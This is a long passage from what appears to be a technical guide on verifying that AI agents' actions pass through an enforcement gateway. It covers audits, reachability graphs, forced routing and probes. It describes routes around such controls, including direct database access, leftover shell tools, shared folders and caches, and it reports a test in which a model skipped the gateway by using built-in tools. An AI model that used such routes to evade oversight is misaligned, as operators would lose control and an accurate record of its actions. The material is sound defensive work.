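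A more basic difficulty is that the agent may have no identity of its own. Cloudflare's *WriteGuard* describes the company's internal tool servers, where an agent works with the permissions of the employee who runs it. The services behind those servers receive the employee's credentials and nothing that identifies the agent. Cloudflare chose this because separate agent accounts would add a second set of permissions to manage and make it less clear which person was responsible.

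Suppose the audit log has 300 actions under one employee's account, and the gateway forwarded 180 of them for the employee's agent. The other 120 may be the employee's own work, direct requests by the agent, or a mixture. The gateway could therefore have handled anywhere from 60% to 100% of the agent's actions.

WriteGuard labels each write that passes through a tool server with the client's name and session details, which lets Cloudflare distinguish those writes from the employee's own. Writes that an agent makes directly get no such label and look like the employee's. Giving the agent a separate credential would distinguish them if the agent used only that credential, but it would also create the administrative work that Cloudflare wanted to avoid.

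### Comparing a bill with the gateway's log

For requests to a model, the provider's bill offers a cruder comparison. Providers usually charge by the *token*, a piece of text that is often a word or part of a word. Suppose a provider bills a company for 12.0 million tokens in a month and the gateway logged 10.2 million. The share missing from the gateway's log is

(12.0 − 10.2) ÷ 12.0 = 0.15

On these figures, 15% of the tokens went elsewhere and coverage by tokens is 85%. Before treating the missing 1.8 million as bypasses, the investigator should rule out several innocent causes:

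- **Retries.** The gateway may send a request three times after network errors but log only the successful attempt. The provider may charge for every attempt it processed.
- **Clock differences.** The provider's month may begin at midnight in a different time zone from the gateway's. Some charges may also appear on the bill a day or more after the request.
- **Counting rules.** The provider may charge for hidden reasoning, or for text generated after the client disconnected. The gateway may estimate tokens by a different method, or leave out repeated input that the provider bills at a lower rate.

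These errors can also hide a bypass. If the gateway counts tokens for requests that the provider rejected and did not bill, its total will be too high and can match the provider's even when some requests bypassed the gateway.

Usage figures for each credential can distinguish many innocent discrepancies from real bypasses. Suppose the gateway has its own credential for the provider, and the provider's figures show 10.9 million tokens under that credential and 1.1 million under one issued to a developer. The developer's tokens, about 9% of the bill, probably bypassed the gateway. The remaining discrepancy is 0.7 million tokens that the provider counted under the gateway's credential but the gateway did not. Retries or different counting rules may explain it, but so might someone using a copy of the gateway's credential on a laptop.

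The bill covers only the company's own accounts with that provider, so it leaves out employees' personal accounts and any model that runs locally. Like the base-URL comparison on the endpoint, it covers requests to the model but not tool calls.

### Agents hosted in a provider's cloud

Some agents never run on the company's machines. Canale and Soulis mention GitHub's cloud coding agent, which edits files and runs tests in a development environment that GitHub hosts. An employee may start it from a browser, but no agent process runs on the laptop for a scan to find. Its tool calls go directly from the provider's data centre to the services it uses, without crossing the company's office network. The company usually cannot install a kernel sensor or capture traffic in that data centre.

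The provider's bill and the records of the services the hosted agent calls are often the only evidence left. If the company has configured the agent to use the company's gateway, an investigator can follow the same four steps as for any other agent. Requests to the company's own database would appear in a log the company controls, and the company could also set the database to refuse direct requests.

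The comparison is weaker if the hosted agent works on data held by the same provider, such as code in a repository. The provider then both runs the agent and writes the audit log, so the log is independent only of the company's gateway. If the log omits an action that bypassed the gateway, comparing it with the gateway's log will not reveal the action. The bill may still reveal a large omission, for example if it charges for hours of agent work on a day when the audit log has no agent activity.

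## Auditing configuration and proving routes from it

Bills, service logs and kernel records contain only past requests. If an agent has a direct route to the customer database but has never used it, the route will not appear in them. An auditor can find the route before the agent uses it by reading the configuration of the agent, its machine and the network, and then computing whether any path bypasses the gateway.

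### What an audit reads

An audit has to start from the effects that the gateway is supposed to control. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), a specification for permits that high-risk agent actions must carry, requires anyone who claims complete mediation to state which effects are protected, which components can produce them and which alternative routes the deployment has excluded. For the customer-support agent, the effect is reading a customer's record. The customer service can produce it, and so can the database behind the service, an administrator's console or a reporting server with its own database password. The auditor works back from these components to the agent and collects the settings along the way:

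| Source | What the auditor looks for | Example of a worrying entry |
|---|---|---|
| Harness settings | Built-in tools, permission rules, sub-agents | A command shell next to the gateway's tools |
| Tool-server lists | The address or start command of every server, for the user and for each project | A remote server with an address other than the gateway's |
| Proxy variables and base URLs | Where programs should send requests, and the exceptions | The customer service's host name in `NO_PROXY`, a list of hosts to contact directly |
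| Firewall and routing rules | Which machines may connect to which | An old rule that admits the agent's machine to the database |
| Credentials | What each key opens and which machines hold a copy | The database password in the agent's environment |

An auditor has to read these entries together. A database password on the agent's machine does not create a bypass if the firewall blocks every route to the database, and an open route may be useless without a password. An auditor who gives each list to a different team may receive five reports of minor problems and miss that two of them together create a working bypass.

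An auditor can also use configuration to settle some of the entries marked "depends" in guardscope's table. For example, Toyoda and colleagues explain that a control in the harness checks delegated work if the sub-agent shares the parent's dispatcher, the part of the harness that runs tool calls. The auditor can often tell from the harness's settings whether the dispatcher is shared.

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) sorts side effects into six families (files, processes, network requests, code repositories, memory and delegation) and gives a test for bypasses in each. For example, any alternative network client must need the same permission as the usual one, and the deployment must deny or wrap direct file functions. The paper's integrity claim does not cover routes that a deployment leaves outside the control.

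A tool-server list contains addresses and start commands, which reveal little about what a server can do. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) describes a program that searches a server's source code and JSON settings for keywords that suggest particular capabilities. The program then runs the server in an isolated container, sends it hostile inputs and uses an eBPF monitor to record its system calls, file operations and connections. An auditor could use such a program to find that a server listed as a document formatter also opens its own network connections.

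### Settings that ask and routes that force

Most of the settings in the table only specify where programs should send their requests. As with base URLs, a program may ignore them. For example, the harness may start a tool that uses a library that does not read `HTTPS_PROXY`, the usual variable for a web proxy. Forced routing works on such programs too.

Istio, an open-source system that manages connections between programs in a computing cluster, can include a component called an egress gateway. Istio's *Egress Gateways* describes it as an exit point where administrators can monitor outgoing traffic and apply rules to it. Installing the gateway does not send any traffic through it. Microsoft Azure's *Deploy egress gateways for Istio service mesh add-on for Azure Kubernetes Service* tells operators to create the routing rules separately.

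Even with those rules, Istio "cannot securely enforce" that all outgoing traffic uses the gateway. The proxy beside each program applies the rules, so a program that bypasses its proxy can still connect directly. The administrator has to add a control outside Istio, such as a firewall that accepts outgoing traffic only from the gateway, or a network policy in Kubernetes, the system that runs the cluster.

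Google Cloud's *Best Practices for using Cloud Service Mesh egress gateways on GKE clusters* combines these measures. The gateway runs on dedicated machines, so administrators can give them different firewall rules from the machines that run applications. Network policies also limit the connections of each group of programs. An auditor of such a cluster has to confirm that the gateway exists, that routing rules send traffic to it, and that a firewall or policy blocks everything else, because otherwise traffic could bypass the gateway.

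An auditor who finds a rule denying all connections from the agent's machine except those to the gateway also needs to check the rules above it. Many firewalls apply the first rule that matches, so an older rule higher in the list could still let the machine reach the database. The auditor also has to note where the filter runs, since one on the agent's machine does not restrict unlisted scripts on other machines.

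In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan built and tested two ways to force routing on a single Linux machine. One uses a network namespace, a private set of network connections that Linux gives to chosen processes. Khan put the tool and the gate in a namespace with no outside connection, so the tool could reach only the gate. The integrations of five agent frameworks still passed their tests there. When a tool without the gate's wrapper tried to connect to an outside address, Linux returned a "network unreachable" error.

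The other way needs no separate namespace. Khan attached eBPF programs to a group of processes at four points, which cover connections and connectionless messages over IPv4 and IPv6. Each program refuses every destination except the gate's address.

Khan calls these arrangements *network-complete* because every effect a confined process has over the network must go through the gate. They are not *environment-complete*, because a process can also affect the world through shared files, local channels to other processes or shared memory. For example, if a support agent writes a file to a shared folder and a nightly job loads everything in that folder into the customer database, the agent has changed the database without opening a network connection. The job's own connection may be legitimate.

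Closing these channels takes further restrictions. Khan used seccomp, a Linux feature that filters a process's system calls, to block file writes, local sockets and shared memory. An unwrapped test tool succeeded on all three channels without the filter and on none with it. Blocking all writes is too strict for many tools, so Khan also used Landlock, another Linux feature, to permit writes only in one working folder. The setup did not restrict reads, so an organisation worried about an agent reading a local copy of customer data would need another rule.

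Forced routing also makes it easier to notice when a developer forgets to route a tool through the gate. If routing depends on a wrapper around each tool, a tool without one works normally and bypasses the gate without any warning. Under forced routing, the same tool fails the first time it tries to connect. The developer may then fix the error by adding an exception to the filter, which is one reason to audit the exceptions as carefully as the rule itself.

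### Overlapping tools

Even with a correctly configured firewall, an agent can avoid a gateway if its harness offers another way to do the same job. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) tested an authorization gateway with two harnesses whose built-in shell, file and web tools were still switched on. The model used the built-in tools to perform the sensitive action and never called the gateway.

Kodathala therefore supplies a scanner that reads the configuration files of common harnesses. The scanner exits with an error status if it finds the gateway alongside built-in tools that overlap with it. Automated deployment systems usually stop on such a status, so a company could use the scanner to block an agent that has both the gateway's file tool and an unrestricted shell from being released.

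The scanner is quick and catches a mistake that is easy to make, but Kodathala ranks it as the weakest of three defences. A stronger one places the agent on an internal network whose only exit is the gateway and gives it no access to the host's files, so a leftover built-in tool can reach little. The strongest keeps credentials on the gateway, so a tool that bypasses the gateway cannot use them.

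This ranking makes sense because the scanner examines only what the harness offers the model, and a harness process can do more than that. For example, a plug-in could open a connection itself without appearing in the list of tools. The scanner must also be able to parse the harness's configuration format, which rules out most home-made scripts. Kodathala's experiments measure how often models refuse attacks and how well the gateway's policy and receipts work, so they don't show how many overlaps the scanner misses.

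### Mediated, blocked or accepted

A broader audit would cover every path, whatever tool or file it involves. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026) propose such an audit for a policy engine developed at their company, SuperAgentX AI. They point out that even a policy that denies everything by default has no effect on an operation that never reaches the engine.

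The proposed audit lists every path through which an agent can affect anything outside its declared boundary and puts each path in one of three classes:

- **Mediated:** the path goes through an enforcement point.
- **Explicitly blocked:** something closes the path.
- **Accepted risk:** the path is open, and the organisation has decided to leave it open.

For the support agent, tool calls through the gateway would count as mediated, and direct database connections that the firewall drops would count as blocked. The shared folder that feeds the nightly job might be an accepted risk, at least until someone changes the job. The scheme is useful because someone must make a decision about every open path on the list, and an auditor can ask who made it and when.

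The classes resemble the checked, prevented and bypassed actions of the earlier sections but apply to paths. If an audit finds eight mediated paths, one blocked path and one accepted risk, coverage by action could still be close to zero, because the agents may send nearly all their requests along the accepted-risk path. *ZeroGate* (2026), which describes a gate for agent actions, warns operators not to include uncovered routes in a claim of enforcement coverage. An organisation that measures coverage should still count actions on accepted-risk paths in the denominator, because otherwise it could raise its coverage by accepting more risks.

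The list of paths may also be long. In a related extension, Raghav and colleagues treat any resource that one agent can write and another can read as a communication channel, including caches, shared datasets and code repositories. They recommend the audit but report no results from carrying it out, so it is unclear how complete such a list would be in a real company or how much work compiling it would take.

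### Deleting the gateway from a graph

Once the auditor has a list of connections, a computer can search it for combinations that a person would overlook. The auditor represents each program or machine as a node and each permitted connection as an arrow, or *edge*, from one node to another. With *a* for the agent, *g* for the gateway and *s* for the service, the property to prove is:

every path from *a* to *s* contains *g*

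To check the property without listing every path, the auditor deletes *g* and its edges from the graph, then searches outward from *a*. If the search reaches *s*, it has found a path that avoids the gateway, which is a counterexample. If it does not, the property holds, because any path without *g* would still be in the graph. The search visits each node and edge at most once, so it is fast even on a large graph. If the organisation has several approved gateways, the auditor deletes all of them.

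Take a network with five nodes: an agent A, a tool server T, a reporting server R, the gateway G and the customer database D. The audit has found six connections:

| Connection | Reason |
|---|---|
| A → G | The harness sends tool calls to the gateway |
| A → T | The harness uses a tool server |
| T → G | The tool server sends its own requests through the gateway |
| G → D | The gateway forwards approved requests |
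| A → R | Internal machines may open reports |
| R → D | The reporting server queries the database |

The agent has no direct connection to the database, so an auditor who checks only for A → D will find nothing wrong. Deleting G removes three connections and leaves A → T, A → R and R → D. From A, the search reaches T, which has no outgoing connections, and R, which connects to D, so the counterexample is A → R → D.

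Someone now has to check what the reporting server does. If it only hands out finished reports, the agent cannot use it to make its own query, and the counterexample may be a false alarm, though the route may still matter if the reports contain customer records. If the server runs queries for any internal machine, the agent can obtain record 4471 through it, using the server's credential. Suppose an administrator fixes this by routing the reporting server's queries through the gateway, which replaces R → D with R → G. With G deleted again, the search reaches only T and R, so the property holds.

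The same test would also pass if the administrator had cut every connection to the database, because no path would exist at all. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026) rules this out by defining a boundary as impossible to bypass only if at least one feasible route exists and every feasible route crosses the boundary. In the example, the auditor should therefore put G back and confirm that A can reach D. The paper also distinguishes correct mediation from cases where the route crosses a disabled or misconfigured boundary. The graph doesn't show this difference, so the test would have given the same result for Equifax's inspection device before and after its certificate expired.

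The auditor must also know whether the gateway forwards requests or only decides whether to allow them. By default, Kodathala's gateway returns a decision and the harness makes the call itself. The harness then needs its own connection to the service, which the search will correctly report as a route around the gateway. In an optional mode, the gateway forwards permitted calls itself, so the harness's connection can be removed.

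### Headers, state and cloud networks

An edge in a real network usually exists only for some traffic. A firewall may admit encrypted web requests from the agent's machine but drop connections to the database's own port, and a router may change an address on the way. *Header space analysis*, a method from 2012, handles this by treating a packet's header as a string of bits, and so as a point in the space of all possible headers. It models each router or firewall as a function that maps one region of this space to another. The method follows whole regions through these functions, so it can cover every possible header without sending a packet.

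*Verifying Isolation Properties in the Presence of Middleboxes* (Panda, Lahav and colleagues, 2014) names header space analysis, Anteater and VeriFlow as the first tools of this kind. All three assume that traffic does not change how the network forwards packets. That assumption is reasonable for routers but fails for many *middleboxes*, devices such as firewalls and caches that process traffic between its endpoints. For example, a firewall may admit traffic from an outside machine only after an inside machine has contacted that machine, so whether the outside machine can get through depends on earlier traffic.

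Panda and colleagues divide the problem in two. A *pipeline invariant* requires all packets with certain headers to pass through a given series of middleboxes before delivery. For example, every packet from the agent to the database must pass through the gateway. Checking such a rule requires only a small extension of the earlier tools. The checker follows the packets from one middlebox to the next and compares the resulting series with the required one.

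Isolation rules take more work to check because they depend on what the middleboxes have stored. The researchers describe each middlebox with a simplified model and pass the models, the network's layout and the rule to Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical constraints. The system can determine whether the rule holds if Z3 finds a solution or proves that none exists, but not if Z3 runs out of time. The system verified a set of isolation rules on a network of 30,000 middleboxes in two to five minutes. This speed depends on the network being designed to treat each flow of packets independently of the others, which lets the system check each series of middleboxes separately.

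Caches show why such a check can matter for agents. Suppose agent A requests record 4471 through the gateway, a cache keeps a copy of the answer, and agent B then gets that copy. B now has the record, but the gateway never applied its policy to B's request. B has exchanged no packets with the database, and a search for routes from B to the database may find none. Panda and colleagues include this kind of leak in their isolation rules, which cover content as well as packets.

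The method does not verify that a real middlebox behaves like its model, and it cannot check rules about what packets contain, such as whether a certain string gets through. A proof could therefore show that the agent's requests pass through the gateway's machine, but not that the gateway reads the tool calls inside them.

Cloud providers now offer route analysis as a service. They already store their customers' routing tables and firewall rules, so they can build the graph from those. Amazon's Reachability Analyzer and Google Cloud's Connectivity Tests compute whether one resource can reach another and list the steps in between. Amazon's Network Access Analyzer finds all paths that fit a description and can exclude those that pass through a chosen resource, such as a firewall. Any remaining path is a counterexample to the claim that all such paths pass through that resource. These services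 analyse network connections, so an auditor still needs another method for a shared folder or a local tool server on a laptop.

### Closing every equivalent path

An agent's tools can also form a graph. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Holds the Pen?*, built SpecHarness, which checks an agent's work against its written instructions. SpecHarness can refuse an action before the agent takes it, but this doesn't prevent the result if the agent can achieve it another way. For example, if SpecHarness refuses to let a file tool overwrite `report.csv`, the agent might overwrite it with a shell command.

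The researchers therefore allow SpecHarness to claim that it prevents an action only if the action is *closed*:

Closed(*a*) ⇔ for every available path *π*: if *π* ~ *a*, then Governed(*π*, *a*) or Denied(*π*)

Here *a* is the action, and *π* ~ *a* means the path *π* can produce an equivalent effect. Governed(*π*, *a*) means the path goes through the authorization procedure for *a*, and Denied(*π*) means the system blocks the path. This condition is stricter than the audit Raghav and colleagues propose, because it has no class for accepted risks, so a single open path disqualifies the action.

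To apply the condition, Li and colleagues drew a graph of the tools, wrappers, ways to start other programs and file stores that an agent could reach. They then ran 1,628 stress tests on the parts of the system that were candidates for prevention:

| Kind of test | Cases | Bypasses |
|---|---|---|
| Starting another program | 132 | 4 |
| Handling of file paths | 264 | 3 |
| Alternate path to the same effect | 176 | 2 |
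| Fallback path | 176 | 2 |
| Direct access | 220 | 0 |
| Malformed proposal | 220 | 0 |
| Permission token used outside its scope | 220 | 0 |
| Expired permission token | 220 | 0 |

SpecHarness handled all 880 cases of direct access, malformed proposals and misused tokens correctly. All 11 bypasses came from the other 748 cases, in which the agent reached the effect indirectly. Testing only whether the control refuses forbidden requests would have missed them.

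Li and colleagues excluded the affected paths or parts of the system from the claim of prevention, and report that no unresolved bypass remained in the parts still covered. The exclusions greatly narrowed the claim. SpecHarness had extracted 250 mandatory requirements from the 87 tasks in the SkillsBench benchmark, but only 110 (44%) ended up under preventive control. For the other 140, SpecHarness lets the action happen on an isolated channel and checks the result before accepting it. One part of the system can serve several requirements, so the 11 bypasses do not correspond one-to-one with these 140 requirements.

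The 44% is a share of requirements, and the 1,617 correct tests out of 1,628 are a share of cases that the researchers chose, so neither figure measures the share of an agent's actions that the control would check in use. The result is more useful for showing how much an honest claim has to leave out. Because Li and colleagues insisted that every equivalent path be closed, they gave up the claim of prevention for more than half of their mandatory requirements. Checking afterwards may be good enough for a company that only needs to detect bad results before they leave an isolated workspace, but it would not help with an email that has already gone out.

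### When the model and the network differ

A route proof covers only the routes in its graph. If nobody had told the auditor about the reporting server in the five-node example, the graph would have only four nodes. After deleting the gateway, the search would stop at T, and the auditor would report that every path to the database crosses the gateway. That conclusion would be false even though the calculation was correct. Li and colleagues therefore exclude undeclared external channels from their guarantee, along with faults in the components they trust and effects their system cannot observe.

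Including an edge that does not exist in practice is less dangerous than missing a real one. The extra edge produces a false alarm, which someone can investigate, while a missing edge can produce a false proof that gives nobody a reason to look further. An auditor who is unsure whether two machines can communicate should therefore include the connection. Endpoint scans and flow records can supply edges that the configuration files omit, and the graph is wrong if it rules out a connection that appears in a flow record.

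A proof also describes the settings at only one moment. Suppose an engineer opens a route to the database at 9 a.m. to fix a fault and closes it at 5 p.m. Audits that run every midnight will pass before and after, although agents could have bypassed the gateway for eight hours. Repeating the search after every change would find the route if the change goes through a system that triggers the search. A history of rule changes lets an auditor reconstruct the graph for any hour.

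The settings in a file may also differ from those in force. A harness that read its proxy variables at startup may keep using the old values after an administrator changes them. Kubernetes accepts a network policy even if the cluster's network software does not support such policies, and the policy then has no effect. Landlock also does nothing on a kernel where it isn't active, so Khan began the Landlock test by attempting a write that the rules should block and continued only if the kernel blocked it.

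Auditors can avoid some of these errors by reading the rules from the running firewall instead of its configuration file. This does not reveal a fault in the firewall itself, or a credential that works on more services than its documentation lists. *ZeroGate* therefore advises operators to try calling the service directly with the agent's actual credentials before relying on a gate.

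## Testing with deliberate traffic

A *probe* is a harmless request that someone sends to test whether a control intercepts it. For example, a tester might call the service directly with the agent's own credentials. This tests, on the running system, one of the connections that an audit predicts are possible.

Investigators need two kinds of probe. A *refusal probe* is a request, sent by the normal route, for something the policy must refuse, such as the record of an invented customer whom the support agent may not look up. It tests whether the control is working. A *direct probe* is a harmless request sent straight to the service to test whether the agent has a route that avoids the gateway.

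### Reading the result

After either kind of probe, the investigator looks for the request in the service's log and in the gateway's log. There are four possible results:

| Reached the service? | In the gateway's log? | Refusal probe | Direct probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The control refused the request, as it should | The network diverted the request to the gateway, which refused it |
| No | No | Something else stopped the request, or the control refused it without a record | Something blocked the direct route, or the probe itself failed |
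| Yes | Yes | The control allowed the request, or logged a refusal that it did not enforce | The network diverted the request to the gateway, which allowed it |
| Yes | No | The request bypassed the control, or crossed it unexamined | A direct route is open |

A control that refuses everything would pass a refusal probe, so the investigator should also send a permitted request. Guardscope's readiness test is a refusal probe that runs once, before a measurement, but a company can run such a probe every day. At Equifax, a daily encrypted message that the inspection device was supposed to flag would probably have revealed the expired certificate within a day.

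The result of a direct probe depends on what counts as reaching the service. If the database returns "access denied", the network route is open and only the credential check stopped the request. An agent that obtained a credential the database accepts could use the same route.

### Testing the deployment

Operators often begin by running a gate in shadow mode, in which it records what it would have decided but blocks nothing. *ZeroGate* points out that this can reveal missing integrations but cannot demonstrate that the gate prevents anything. Before an operator relies on the gate for enforcement, the paper recommends three tests of the deployment:

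1. **Call the destination from the agent's real credential context.** The probe should come from the agent's own machine and account, with the agent's keys. An administrator's laptop may be subject to different firewall rules, so a probe from there could fail even though the agent's would succeed.
2. **Stop the gate.** If customer lookups keep arriving at the service, the agents have another route. If the lookups stop, the agents were relying on the gate, although a route that none of them tried may still be open.
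3. **Try alternate workers.** These are other programs that could carry out the same operation, such as a background job with its own credential. None of them should be able to do so without the gate.

Stopping the gate can reveal a fallback that never runs in normal operation. Some software contacts a service directly when its usual route does not respond, and *ZeroGate* warns that such a fallback, hidden inside normal retry logic, defeats the gate. The paper accepts that an organisation may need an emergency path, but says it should have separate authorization, a defined scope and a record of every use. A successful test interrupts the agents' work, so an operator would normally schedule it or run it on a copy of the deployment.

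These tests are recommendations, and *ZeroGate* reports no results from them. The paper acknowledges that its research prototype does not achieve complete mediation against a hostile program that holds the privileged credential. The prototype relies on the program that runs the agent's actions to keep that credential safe.

A single direct call tests only one kind of effect. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* gives a negative check (a check that something does not work) for each of its six families of effect, and another for software packages and automated builds. The example probes in the last column do not come from the paper.

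| Effect | What the check requires | Example of a harmless probe |
|---|---|---|
| Files | The deployment denies or wraps direct file functions and helper programs | Create an empty test file without the approved file tool |
| Processes | Command text from untrusted sources does not run | Put a command that prints one word in a test document |
| Network | Other network clients need the same permission | Request a test page with a second client |
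| Code repositories | Nobody can reuse an approved change on a different version | Submit an approved change to another version of a test repository |
| Memory | Reads of unlabelled or outdated entries fail | Request a test entry that has no source label |
| Delegation | Quoted text is untrusted again when another agent reads it | Pass a quoted, harmless instruction to a second agent |
| Packages and builds | Installation scripts need their own authorization | Install a test package whose script writes an empty file |

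Some of these checks test the gate's decisions rather than look for a route around it. The repository check, for example, tests whether the gate accepts an old approval for a new situation, so a failure would mean that a request reached the gate and the gate decided it wrongly. The paper's evaluation, which observed no unauthorized executions in 400 code-repository episodes, also concerns requests that cross the gate.

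### An existing duty in card payments

The payment-card industry already requires tests of this kind. Companies that handle card data often isolate the systems involved from the rest of their network (*segmentation*). The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024) requires companies that do this to carry out penetration tests, in which a person tries to get through the isolation as an attacker would.

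Under requirement 11.4.5, a company must test its segmentation at least once every 12 months and after any change to it. The tests must cover every segmentation method in use and confirm that the card-data systems are isolated from all systems outside the scope of the standard. The tester may be an employee but must be organizationally independent. Requirement 11.4.6 shortens the interval to six months for service providers, which handle card data for other companies, because the providers' networks tend to be more complex and change more often. The council's *How often must service providers test penetration testing segmentation controls* (2025) confirms that no more than six months may pass between tests.

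These rules come from version 4.0.1 of the standard, which is still current. The council invited comments on this version in June 2026 as it began work on the next one, according to its *Request for Comments*.

PCI DSS requires assessors to examine both the segmentation controls and the results of the latest penetration test, so a correct configuration is not enough. The same reasoning applies to forced routing, which is also a form of isolation. The standard's yearly test is less suitable for agents, because one line of configuration can open a new route that could go undiscovered for months. Its requirement to test after every change would be more useful, provided that someone learns of the change. The PCI Security Standards Council recommends testing service providers' segmentation as often as possible.

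### Finding out what stopped a probe

If a direct probe to the database appears in neither log, the filter may have dropped it, or the probe may have failed for another reason, such as a mistyped address. Internet researchers have dealt with a similar problem since at least 2005, when the Spoofer project began testing *source-address filtering*, in which a network is supposed to discard outgoing packets that carry a false sender address.

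An outsider cannot test this, because the origin of a packet with a false address is unknown. CAIDA's *Spoofer*, a page by the research group that now runs the project, explains that the test needs a machine inside the network or immediately upstream of it. Volunteers therefore run a program that sends packets with false addresses to the project's server. Beverly and Bauer (2005), in *The Spoofer Project*, describe the precautions in the original design:

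- The program sent five packets for each false address, at random intervals, in case the network lost some of them.
- Each false address had its own random identifier, so the server could tell which packets had arrived.
- The packets used a port that most networks leave open, which made it unlikely that an unrelated filter would drop them.
- The program then opened an ordinary connection and reported which packets it had tried to send.

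This report let the server distinguish packets that disappeared on the way from packets that never left. In 142 cases the volunteer's operating system refused to send the packets, and in another 110 a router replaced the false address with a real one. Beverly and Bauer drew no conclusions about the networks in these cases. An investigator who tests a gateway should likewise record a probe that never left the agent's machine as no result, because counting it as blocked would make the gateway look more effective than it is.

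Testing from inside also showed that routers that translate private addresses into public ones don't always stop packets with false addresses, though many people had believed they would do so as a side effect. Luckie, Beverly and colleagues, in *Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation*, found that in the year to August 2019, such packets got out of 6.4% of the address blocks that volunteers tested from behind these routers.

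Research on *route-origin validation* shows how easily an observer can mistake the effect of something else for the effect of a filter. Networks announce to each other which addresses they can deliver to, and a signed registry lists which network may announce each block of addresses. Some networks discard announcements that conflict with the registry. An earlier study tried to identify these networks from ordinary routing data. It looked for networks that appeared on the path to a valid block but not on the path to an invalid block from the same source, and concluded that 9 of the 100 largest networks were filtering.

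Reuter, Bush and colleagues (2017), in *Towards a Rigorous Methodology for Measuring Adoption of RPKI Route Validation*, repeated the analysis with more data and found four filtering networks, none among the largest 100. They then drew 5,000 random samples of 44 observation points, the number in the earlier study. In 82% of the samples, at least half of the networks classified as filtering were false positives, because the full data showed them passing on invalid routes. Most of the differences between paths began at the first step from the source, which suggests that the source had announced its blocks through different providers to manage its traffic. *SoK* (2024), a survey of this research, also warns that passive measurements are prone to such false positives.

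Reuter and colleagues replaced observation with a controlled experiment. They announced two blocks of addresses in the same way, with both valid at first, and kept only the observation points that used the same route to both. They then changed the registry to make one block invalid. If an observation point changed its route to that block alone, the registry change had to be the cause. The experiment identified three filtering networks, and the operators of all three confirmed the result. One of them stopped appearing as a filterer in August 2017, and its operator confirmed that it had switched the filter off in July.

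An investigator can adapt this design to a gateway. Suppose a filter on the agent's machine should block all traffic except to the gateway. The investigator sets up two identical test services elsewhere on the network and probes both from that machine. Both probes should fail. The investigator then adds a temporary exception for one service and repeats the probes. If only that service answers, the filter caused the earlier failure. If neither answers, something else was blocking the probes, so their failure is no evidence about the filter.

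That other obstacle may be a second filter further along the route. *Beyond the Next Hop* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes recent experiments that separate a network's own filtering from the protection it receives from networks upstream. The distinction matters for an agent on a laptop because, in the office, the company's main firewall may block a direct probe even if the laptop's own filter is switched off. Once the employee takes the laptop home, the agent could connect directly.

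Tian and colleagues also note that controlled experiments are not designed to describe the invalid announcements that occur naturally. Similarly, a probe can show that an agent could bypass the gateway, but not how often agents do. To find that out, the investigator still has to compare records of the agents' real requests with the gateway's log.

### What 300 failed connections establish

Suppose an investigator makes 300 direct probes, all of which leave the machine correctly, and none reaches the service. If a share *p* of all possible probes would connect, the chance that 300 independent random probes all fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

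(1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup> = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/300</sup> ≈ 0.0099

The investigator can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of possible probes would connect. If none of *n* probes connects, the upper bound is roughly 3 ÷ *n*, so 30 probes give a bound of about 10% and 3,000 give about 0.1%. These bounds are one-sided. A two-sided interval, like the one calculated earlier for Agent Detector's false alarms, would extend to 1.2% rather than 1%.

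The 1% bound applies to whatever the investigator sampled. If each probe is a random combination of machine, service, route and time, the bound limits the share of those combinations that are open. Agents could still send most of their requests through the few open combinations, so the share of actions that bypass the gateway could be much higher than 1%.

The calculation also fails if the probes are not independent. Suppose a company has 1,000 machines that run agents, and 200 of them lack the filter. An investigator who picks one machine at random and sends 300 probes from it has an 80% chance of picking one with a filter. The filter would then block all 300, and the formula would give an upper bound of 1% even though 20% of the machines have no filter. Repeated probes from one machine mostly test the same filter, so they count as one observation when estimating the share of machines without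 a filter. With *n* = 1, the upper bound is 95%, which is almost uninformative. Sending one probe from each of 300 randomly chosen machines would be practically certain to find one without a filter.

*ZeroGate* applies this caution to its own figures. In a test, the gate allowed none of the 1,360 inputs it should have refused, which gives a 95% interval of zero to 0.28% for the error rate. But the test's 1,460 inputs, including 100 the gate should have allowed, came from only 292 distinct combinations of scenario and setting, and many were closely related. The paper therefore treats the interval as descriptive, not as a bound on errors in a real deployment.

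Testing only known routes causes a different error, because an unlisted route may be open. In the five-node network from the audit, the agent could reach the database through a reporting server. If the investigator listed only the direct connection to the database, all 300 probes would fail while the route through the reporting server stayed open. More probes would tighten the bound on the direct route but would never test the other one. Similarly, probes that run only at midnight would miss a route open only during the day, as the nightly audits did.

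Choosing machines at random is also hard, especially if the tests depend on volunteers. Luckie and colleagues warn that people interested in security are more likely to take part in Spoofer, and that one test may not represent a whole network. Even after they made the program repeat its tests weekly, 32% of the networks produced results in only one week in more than three years. To check how well the data generalized, they used earlier tests to predict the results from new addresses. By August 2019, the predictions identified more than 80% of the machines that could send false addresses over IPv6, the newer internet protocol, but only 50% to 70% over the older IPv4. A company can avoid much of this bias by drawing machines from its own inventory, but it would still miss unlisted machines.

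Penetration testers look for the weakest point instead of sampling at random. A single direct connection disproves the claim that no direct route exists, and a skilled tester may find one much sooner than random probes would. If the tester finds nothing, however, the 3 ÷ *n* rule does not apply, because the probes were not random. The PCI Security Standards Council warns that a penetration test with no findings usually reflects the tester's shortcomings more than the strength of the defences. The two approaches work best together. The tester looks for routes missing from the list, and the investigator adds any that turn up before drawing the next random sample.

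## Making each request prove that it passed the gateway

Even a skilled tester can miss a route around the gateway, and every new tool or machine may add one. A service can make such routes useless by refusing any request that lacks proof it came through the gateway. An agent could still connect to the customer database directly, but the database would not return record 4471, so the attempt would count as prevented.

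This approach also gives the auditor fewer places to check. The routes to a database depend on settings scattered across harnesses, laptops, routers and firewalls, whereas the addresses, certificates and accounts that the database accepts are mostly in its own settings.

### Four checks at the service

A service can use any of four checks, listed here from weakest to strongest:

| The service accepts a request if | Effect of a leaked secret | Effect of a second way in |
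|---|---|---|
| It comes from the gateway's address | There is no secret to leak, but any program that shares the address gets in | Agents can send requests from any other permitted address |
| The sender proves that it holds the gateway's private key | Anyone with a copy of the key can connect until the company revokes the certificate | Agents can use any other certificate the service accepts |
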